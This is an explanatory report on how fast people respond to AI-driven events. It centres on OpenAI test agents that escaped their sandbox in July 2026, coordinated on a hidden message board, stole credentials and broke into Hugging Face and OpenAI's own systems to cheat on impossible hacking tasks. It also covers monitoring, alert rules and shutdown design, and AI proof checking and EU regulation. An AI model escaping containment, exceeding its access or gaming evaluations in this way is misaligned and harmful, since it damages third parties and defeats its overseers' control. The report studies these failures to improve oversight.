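Breaking in is one part of a cyber operation. Lohn argues that operations stay slow wherever people have to weigh aims and risks. A government with secret access to a rival's power grid has to judge how the rival would respond to an attack and decide whether to use the access or keep gathering intelligence. AI can prepare the options sooner, but it can't make a cabinet agree on how much retaliation is tolerable. A cabinet that acts before it has agreed takes a large risk to save a few hours.

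The argument that attackers' slow strategic decisions protect their targets is much weaker for criminals. A gang that wants a ransom already knows its aim, and a gang protected by its host country has little reason to fear retaliation. Slow decisions therefore protect a power grid from sabotage better than they protect a hospital from extortion, and the hospital is also more likely to be months behind on its software updates.

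Lohn wrote in April 2025, before the surge, and called his assessments preliminary. He found no single answer to whether AI would favour attack or defence, and that still seems right. AI has helped Microsoft repair its own code on a scale nobody managed before, but it has also left volunteers with thousands of unrepaired flaws. His point about slow decisions depends on people directing the attack, and in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

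## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a program. OpenAI ran the agents in a closed environment that should have kept them off the open internet. It also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see the most they could do. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Without anyone telling them to, they reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to look for something that would help them pass.

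An internal OpenAI research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives times for the actions of both the agents and the staff, often to the minute, so readers can compare their speeds more closely than in most accidents.

### Six days of agent activity

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet |
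| 8 July, 16:01 | Started a message board on one of OpenAI's internal servers |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face logins that they had found online |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Copied a private dataset of 731 megabytes to OpenAI's test environment |
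| 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took the last action that Hugging Face could recover |

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its timeline, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes. That gives

387,960 seconds ÷ 17,600 actions ≈ 22 seconds per action

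across all the agents together. The pace varied a lot. By the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents managed one action every 76 seconds on 10 July and one every 11 seconds on 11 July, the day they got in.

A person at a keyboard can easily do something every 11 seconds, but not for four and a half days without sleep, and few attackers have hundreds of helpers. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' records for OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The recovered actions average only 25 per attacker, so the agents' advantage was more in how much they did together than in how quickly each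 one acted.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A supervisor reading one every five seconds, without a break, would have needed four days to finish.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. They could try again immediately, but each attempt left more evidence for Hugging Face's staff to interpret. The agents still got from the internet to Hugging Face's internal data in just over three days. They gained administrator-level control over several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of the company's servers.

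### Eight weeks of human response

| Date | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | Responders investigated a server that had failed late on 4 July, found that agents had taken control of it and switched it off |
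| 6 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut the intruders off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had broken in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI received a new alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
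| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role |

The enquiry of 17 July shows how little OpenAI knew. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company learned of its agents' break-in about a week after it happened. Three days after the enquiry, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two that its intruder had taken, a detail that the programmer Willison highlights in his early chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

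Much of this happened at weekends. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday and the server investigation on a Sunday. The agents first obtained Hugging Face's data on a Saturday, and its staff cut them off on the Monday. OpenAI's alert of 19 July arrived on a Sunday, just after five in the morning at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing slowed anyone down. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the timing may have slowed its response.

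### Which step was slow at OpenAI

People at OpenAI saw agents communicating and going online more than six weeks before the break-in, but nobody there noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI had software that checked its models' chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts) for dangerous plans, but didn't run it on these evaluations. The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first looked at Hugging Face's internal data, and it concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems.

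The most damaging delay was in orienting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not grasp that agents had built a message board, or why it mattered, although a team had seen one in May. The responders of 27 June had found it too. On 5 July the staff therefore treated the problem as a compromised server. They blocked the flaw the agents had used, withdrew the shared login and built a new server, which also wiped the message board.

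Those repairs were sensible for a damaged server, but they did not address the agents' habit of looking for other ways out and telling each other about them. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later.

Once people at both companies compared their evidence, they quickly linked the break-in to OpenAI, within about a day of the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had the stolen credentials. Hugging Face knew which credentials it had cancelled, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. A full explanation took much longer. OpenAI published its account 37 days after the link was made, and Wijk and colleagues still call their own investigation brief and preliminary.

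The two most important decisions seem to have taken little time. On 27 June the staff on call let the run continue, and on 7 July OpenAI restarted the evaluations. OpenAI doesn't explain the first decision. The test was supposed to produce hacking, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking to mean it was working. A faster decision would have been no better, because the people making it lacked the facts from May or didn't see their importance.

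OpenAI usually took hours to act. It switched off the compromised server on the day it discovered the compromise. On 19 July it began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert, and the next day it blocked ExploitGym completely. Finding every copy of the models was harder. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped one more version.

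### Detection and analysis at Hugging Face

Hugging Face responded first, although it had less information. It had no access to the agents' reasoning and didn't know who was running them. Its staff ended the intrusion about 58 hours after the agents first obtained internal data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security signals helped find the connection between them.

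Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but noze reports that the company's systems didn't raise their priority as they should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports instead that the AI tools did connect the signals, but the alert never reached the staff on call. In both accounts, Hugging Face's software had enough information for staff to have been warned sooner.

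AI made the most difference after detection. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from distractions. It says this took hours instead of days. The first models it tried, which other companies hosted, refused because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

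The company says this let it match its adversary's speed. That overstates it, because the agents had already been inside for more than two days. But analysis that takes only hours does shorten the time a company spends not knowing which passwords to change or which customers to warn. Other companies could lose that advantage if they don't find out until an emergency that their usual model won't help.

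### The harm

The agents read five datasets that seem to contain hacking challenges and their solutions, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took many credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It could cancel the credentials but could not undo the copying of private data, so some irreversible harm had occurred by the morning of 11 July.

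The harm stayed small largely because the agents' goal was to pass a test. A criminal gang with the same access over the same weekend could have encrypted Hugging Face's files and demanded a ransom, or altered software that other companies download. The time to irreversible harm therefore depended on the agents' goal as well as their speed, and OpenAI had no control over either at that point.

The legal response was slower still. Schneier asked on 3 August why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American law against computer break-ins. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month, about six weeks after the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A gap in European reporting duties also left the case uncovered.

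### Whether people were too slow

The response-time test gives a fairly clear answer for the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first obtained Hugging Face's internal data at 04:38 on 11 July. That left 76.5 hours in which stopping the evaluations would have prevented the break-in. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff needed about 5.6 hours to get from an alert to the first stopped runs. Had they received a similar alert when the agents got online, and worked no faster, they would have finished with nearly three days to spare:

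76.5 hours − 5.6 hours ≈ 71 hours

Counting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff had two weeks to respond. The main failure was organisational, because people had seen the signs but the company didn't get them to anyone who both understood them and had the authority to stop the tests. OpenAI partly concedes this. Its technical report says that some early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should" have.

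In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues that the incident was more a failure of ordinary security work than a demonstration of what AI can do. Engineers have known for decades that closed test environments eventually leak, he says, and they plan for it with further barriers and monitoring. OpenAI put a model it had trained to find security flaws into an environment that wasn't built for hostile programs.

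His criticism of the environment is persuasive, but he understates the agents' part. Human testers who hit an impossible task don't usually assemble hundreds of colleagues and break into another company within days. Poor organisation at one firm also can't explain every case, because Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests too, according to Axios.

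Speed mattered much more on 19 July. While OpenAI's staff investigated the 12:03 alert, agents continued to break into the company's own systems. By 14:43 they had begun reading a set of 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine outside their test environment, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved one of the hacking tasks. The staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert, which was reasonably quick for a Sunday morning but too late to prevent any of these events.

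Hugging Face's experience also suggests that poor organisation does more harm when an attack is fast. A company that answers serious alerts only on weekdays might still stop an intruder who needs a fortnight, but not agents that spread from one server to several groups of servers between Saturday afternoon and Sunday morning.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI now monitors chains of thought in far more of its training and testing. It estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. Even at the pace of 19 July, the staff would have needed less than a quarter of a day.

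The estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, and catching the same behaviour in the same records is easier than catching something new. The July agents also discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but Fortune (2026) cites research showing that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there.

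An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had let the run continue. OpenAI has therefore changed what happens after an alert. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the training run or evaluation.

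On 19 July, the rule would have stopped the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the stored secrets. It would have been less effective against the fastest parts of the July attack. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agents could have carried out about 320 more actions in that hour at their pace of 11 July. That morning, they shared Hugging Face's credentials with other agents less than half an hour after first obtaining its data. A response within an hour is fast enough to interrupt the days of preparation, but too slow once agents have reached a badly protected system.

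The more important change is that staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that agents were moving through the network in ways nobody intended, so they could hardly have called the alert false. The new rule would therefore have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. A responder could still call an alert false by arguing that suspicious behaviour is normal in a hacking test, unless OpenAI defines "false" narrowly enough to exclude that argument.

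### Automatic shutdown

The 30-minute rule still depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is building a system that would end an evaluation if on-call staff didn't respond within a short time. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems, similar to the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges.

Pausing an evaluation only wastes some computer time and delays a result, so OpenAI can probably use a sensitive trigger there. Interrupting a large training run is more disruptive, though OpenAI did pause some training after the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new kind of monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, needs about 20 per cent more computing.

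Choosing the trigger is harder than it was for CME, which could use a 6-point price move. OpenAI's monitors have to distinguish dangerous behavior from behavior that is merely odd. Agents must also be unable to disable the halt. The 956 secrets included credentials for parts of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to disable the tool, but an agent that could do so would have made an automatic shutdown worthless. The shutdown must also cover every running copy, including the kind OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. The company is developing tools to stop evaluations across all its systems by type of agent or task.

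Restarting is a separate problem. Trading in the E-mini could resume before anyone knew why the price had fallen. OpenAI's agents also effectively stopped when staff switched off their server on 5 July, but the company restarted the evaluations two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. Its new procedures are to specify who can approve a restart, and that person will need to know at least as much as the team that saw the message board in May.

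## How mathematicians and cryptographers checked AI results in late 2026

The responders at OpenAI had to use logs and files to work out what their agents had been doing. Mathematicians who receive a proof from an AI system also have a lot of unfamiliar material to examine, but a program can do much of the checking. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced three results that outsiders had good reason to check quickly.

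On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its theorem library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

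On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has based its newest encryption standards on lattice cryptography.

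| Result | Announced | Outside verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certify the proof on 21 November | About a day |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 26 October | Five outside experts accept the proof in November | Two to four weeks |
| Lattice cryptography | 30 November | NIST says on 3 December that it still trusts its standards | Three days |

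These times measure slightly different things. The Lean specialists only had to confirm that a proof was correct. The Yang–Mills committee also had to decide whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem and credited the right people, while NIST had to judge whether its encryption standards were still safe.

### How a program checks a proof

In Lean, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. Lean turns the proof into a very long series of small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib that authors can cite instead of proving again.

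Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles, because people can state false things in Lean as long as they don't try to prove them.

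A slip that makes the formal statement unprovable would come to light when nobody could prove the theorem. A slip that makes the statement too easy is worse, because a valid proof then exists and the kernel accepts it. An author can also cheat by adding an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can "prove" it in one line. *Palomar* (Tao, 2026) announces a registry of Lean-checked results. Tao therefore wants people to look for extra axioms and compare the formal statement with the ordinary one, as well as running the kernel.

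### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

People had settled what the formal statement should say long before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a version of the Riemann hypothesis written for Mathlib. They submitted their paper in March 2025, 20 months before Alpöge's release, and he proved Mathlib's statement instead of writing his own. It covers every complex number s:

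if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the primes. Mathematicians already knew about the zeros at −2, −4 and so on. The statement leaves out s = 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, although Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

The remaining work was mostly computing. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged the checks he ran on the day of the release.

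| Time (UTC) on 20 November | Result |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compile without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel has accepted every file |
| 19:05 | Nanoda, an independently written checker, accepts the whole proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Con-leche, another checker, accepts it after just over three minutes and confirms that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement |
| About 21:55 | Lean4lean, a third independent checker, accepts every file |

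The certification came at 13:55 the next day, about 21 hours after the files had compiled. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, made by the company whose AI had found the proof. This would be a concern if his were the only checks, but dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported file, and other programmers contributed checkers in several languages.

The proof checker con-leche was only just ready when the Riemann proof appeared. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers that year. Some people worried that an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner has never seen one do so unprompted. He started work on a safer checker at the end of July and abandoned his first design after a few weeks. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it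 can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. If the Riemann proof had appeared in June, the specialists would have had to rely on checkers without that guarantee. Like CME's five-second pause, the one-day verdict depended on work people had done beforehand at their own pace.

### Sixteen years for the Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales, who wrote the guide to Lean, had earlier waited years for one of his own proofs to be checked. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A dozen referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right, but couldn't check everything. Hales then set out to have a computer check the whole argument, and his team finished in August 2014.

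That formal proof took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had proved in the 1990s. But line counts make AI look more productive than it is. When Math Inc. formalised a result about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, people later cut the code from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

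The larger change is that an AI can now deliver a proof and its formal version together. The Kepler team spent most of its years translating an argument written for human readers, whereas Alpöge's checkers had nothing to translate. Translation can still delay a result. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported that in September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborators published three results on fluid equations but kept back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished.

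AI-written proofs can also strain ordinary computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to say anything about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Two to four weeks for Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills result without publishing the proof. It gave the material to five outside experts and asked them to verify the proof, explain it, check how it drew on earlier work and decide how to release it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still comparing the formal definitions with the usual ones in physics and mathematics.

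Other mathematicians wanted to see the proof. Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) reported that the committee would release the Lean code first and the 1,147 pages of ordinary text later. The code was due on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, according to Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026).

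By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had finished reviewing the first submission. The theorem that OpenAI originally offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had built was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The mistake was dangerous because a proof checker's kernel would have accepted the weak theorem too. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which proof checkers also can't detect.

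The experience persuaded the committee that a short, fixed delay before release is worthwhile. But it dropped its own delay because it thought physicists as a whole should set such a policy. It then released everything else it had from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed. The label makes this fairly safe if people who share the proofs keep it attached.

Yang–Mills took longer to check than Riemann because the checkers had no short, long-established formal statement to start from. Other results will often lack one too. In October, Axiom Math, a company that formalises mathematics with AI, announced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's AI proved it. The proof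 is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a real group, because the theorem would then be false, but it is weaker evidence that they don't let in too much.

In other cases the Lean statement is easy to read but isn't the one a reader would expect. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Within about five weeks, three papers without Lean code had also been retracted because of a sign error.

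### Three days for lattice cryptography

A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the ones cryptographers use have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is then so hard that cryptographers can use the problem to protect secrets. One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Their proofs are machine-checked, The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

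The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than exponential growth, though still faster than any fixed power. An invented example with n = 1,024 shows the difference:

exponential: 2ⁿ = 2¹⁰²⁴

quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) = 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰

The second number is vastly smaller, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish. So even a correct theorem about how an algorithm's running time grows doesn't show whether anyone can break a particular system. People have to work out which problems the algorithm covers and how large real keys are.

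The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It concluded that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main US standards based on lattices, but expected the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December, in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, that it remained confident in its standards. The panel's assessment is dated November, so it came out no later than the day the papers were published. Its members had probably seen the results in advance, which would have given experts more than three days to check them.

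Even before AI, cryptographers could check such claims quickly when the stakes were high enough. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a paper describing a fast quantum algorithm for a central lattice problem. Eight days later, two specialists independently found a mistake. If the paper had come with a machine-checked proof, they could have skipped that search and spent the week working out what the result meant for real systems.

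If the verdict had been bad, responding to it would have taken longer than reaching it. NIST began looking for quantum-resistant methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024, and its draft timetable gave users until 2035 to stop using the older methods. Meanwhile, a spy agency can store encrypted messages today and read them once an attack works, so the harm to some secrets becomes irreversible years before anyone notices it. As a precaution, NIST has chosen backup methods that don't depend on lattices. Users would still have to install them, but wouldn't have to wait another eight years for a standard.

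### Correct proofs that nobody has explained

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof but looked forward to work that would explain its ideas, since a proof can be certain and still teach people very little. A version of 76,000 lines, about 220 times shorter than the original, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed his computer checks, though it is still far too long to read like an ordinary paper.

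TheHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, relayed another researcher's forecast for OpenAI's October papers. The researcher expected people to read and understand the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, and he said each step would take time. He also complained that even experts found most of the papers hard to read. AI may shorten this step too, since a colleague of his asked Claude to rewrite one of the papers and got a better version.

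The lattice papers show that understanding why a result holds has practical uses. A proof checker can confirm that an attack works as described, but a cryptographer has to know why it works to predict whether it will get stronger.

A rush to check everything could also make mathematics harder to follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal code but oppose doing it as fast as possible, which they think would probably do lasting damage. All seven have worked on formal proof for years. Thirty-two mathematicians who met in October came to a similar view. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts in each subject guide how the libraries are built.

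### Twice as many papers to judge

Human attention became scarce at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. By November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limits each author to five submissions, publishes submissions under their authors' names, and requires each paper to come with a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

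The limit of five is generous, because 333 people working alone could have filled the whole list. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The video is a better idea because an author has to take time to make it and at least appear to understand the result. But it is easy to fake up to a point, since an AI that wrote the paper can also write the script. Live questions would be a harder test, but they would take even more of the reviewers' time.

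*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal that would reduce the incentive to write many papers. A group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A young researcher would then gain little by writing a fourth paper after that date. Questioning candidates properly takes longer than counting their publications, and the October summit's report says that its own proposed changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

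AI can do some of reviewers' routine checking. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formally verify a paper. The referee of a verified paper can concentrate on whether the statement is right and the result is interesting.

### Fields without a proof checker

Theoretical physics is an intermediate case. The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, each with an answer worked out by its contributor. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When the researchers showed it the official answers, it responded with arguments that some were wrong, and it turned out to have solved 49. One of the physicists whose answer contained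 an error now runs an old paper of his through the model every day. A person can therefore check a well-defined calculation quickly without Lean by redoing the disputed step.

Results in quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, can't be checked this way. A machine that could observe its effects is far beyond present technology, and physicists don't fully agree on what a solution would look like. An AI can therefore produce a consistent theory that nobody can test. Even so, submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30 per cent in a year, after growing by no more than 8 per cent in any of the previous 20 years, according to *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

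Most fields still depend on peer review, in which a journal asks a few specialists to read a paper in their spare time. Björk and Solomon's survey *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013) found an average of nine months from submission to publication in chemistry and 18 in business and economics. Those figures are old, and a large increase in AI-assisted papers would tend to lengthen the delays unless AI also helps with the reviewing. Recent papers can move faster. In 2025, Loeffler and Stoll waited 109 days for a journal to accept a paper whose proofs a computer had already checked, which is still over a hundred times as long as the Riemann proof took. Referees also judge whether a paper is clear, original and worth publishing.

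A hundred days of review does no harm if nobody acts on the result in the meantime, but medicine is riskier. On 22 May 2020, the *Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study suggesting that the drug hydroxychloroquine made Covid patients more likely to die. Three days later, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers soon noticed that the hospital data looked implausible, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June because the company that held the data wouldn't let independent reviewers see it. A program can't visit a hospital to check whether the reported patients exist. The *Lancet* later began requiring more than one author to confirm that they had personally seen and verified the data.

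## The EU AI Act and the models it was written for

Legislators rarely correct a mistake as quickly as the *Lancet* did, because hundreds of people have to agree first. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act covers almost every kind of AI, and the last of its main rules will apply in August 2028.

### The timetable

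After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend it and then negotiate a common text. The dates from 2024 onwards come from *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline by European Parliament Research, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council regulation that amended the Act this summer.

| Date | The law | AI models around that time |
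|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 was ten months old |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | The Council and then the Parliament adopt their positions | ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| December 2023 | The two reach a political agreement | Google released Gemini the same week |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, six weeks later |
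| February 2025 | Eight bans apply, for example on social scoring | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was 13 days old |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines | OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | Unknown |
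| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally August 2027) | Unknown |

High-risk systems include programs that sort job applications or score exams, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use is August 2030.

The rules for high-risk systems stalled after legislators had agreed on them. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, for example, and relies on technical standards to explain what that means in practice. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. National governments also fell behind, and only eight of the 27 had named their contact point for enforcement by March 2026,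 seven months after the deadline, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news site.

The EU's postponement of the rules took 250 days from proposal to taking effect, compared with almost 1,200 for the original Act. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. A short amendment is easier to agree on than a new law, and this one had a hard deadline. The Council's announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, says legislators gave the new dates "utmost priority".

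Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only gave the EU more time. She thinks the demands on high-risk systems were excessive to begin with and that the amendment left them mostly unchanged. If she is right, companies will have the same trouble in December 2027. The delay also leaves people with less protection if a faulty program turns them down for a job or a loan before then, although older privacy and discrimination laws still protect them to some extent.

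### General-purpose models

The original proposal sorted AI systems by how they are used. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and required little more than transparency for some others. This works for a program that only scores exams, but a language model can also write poems and sort job applications, and its developer doesn't know how a customer will use it.

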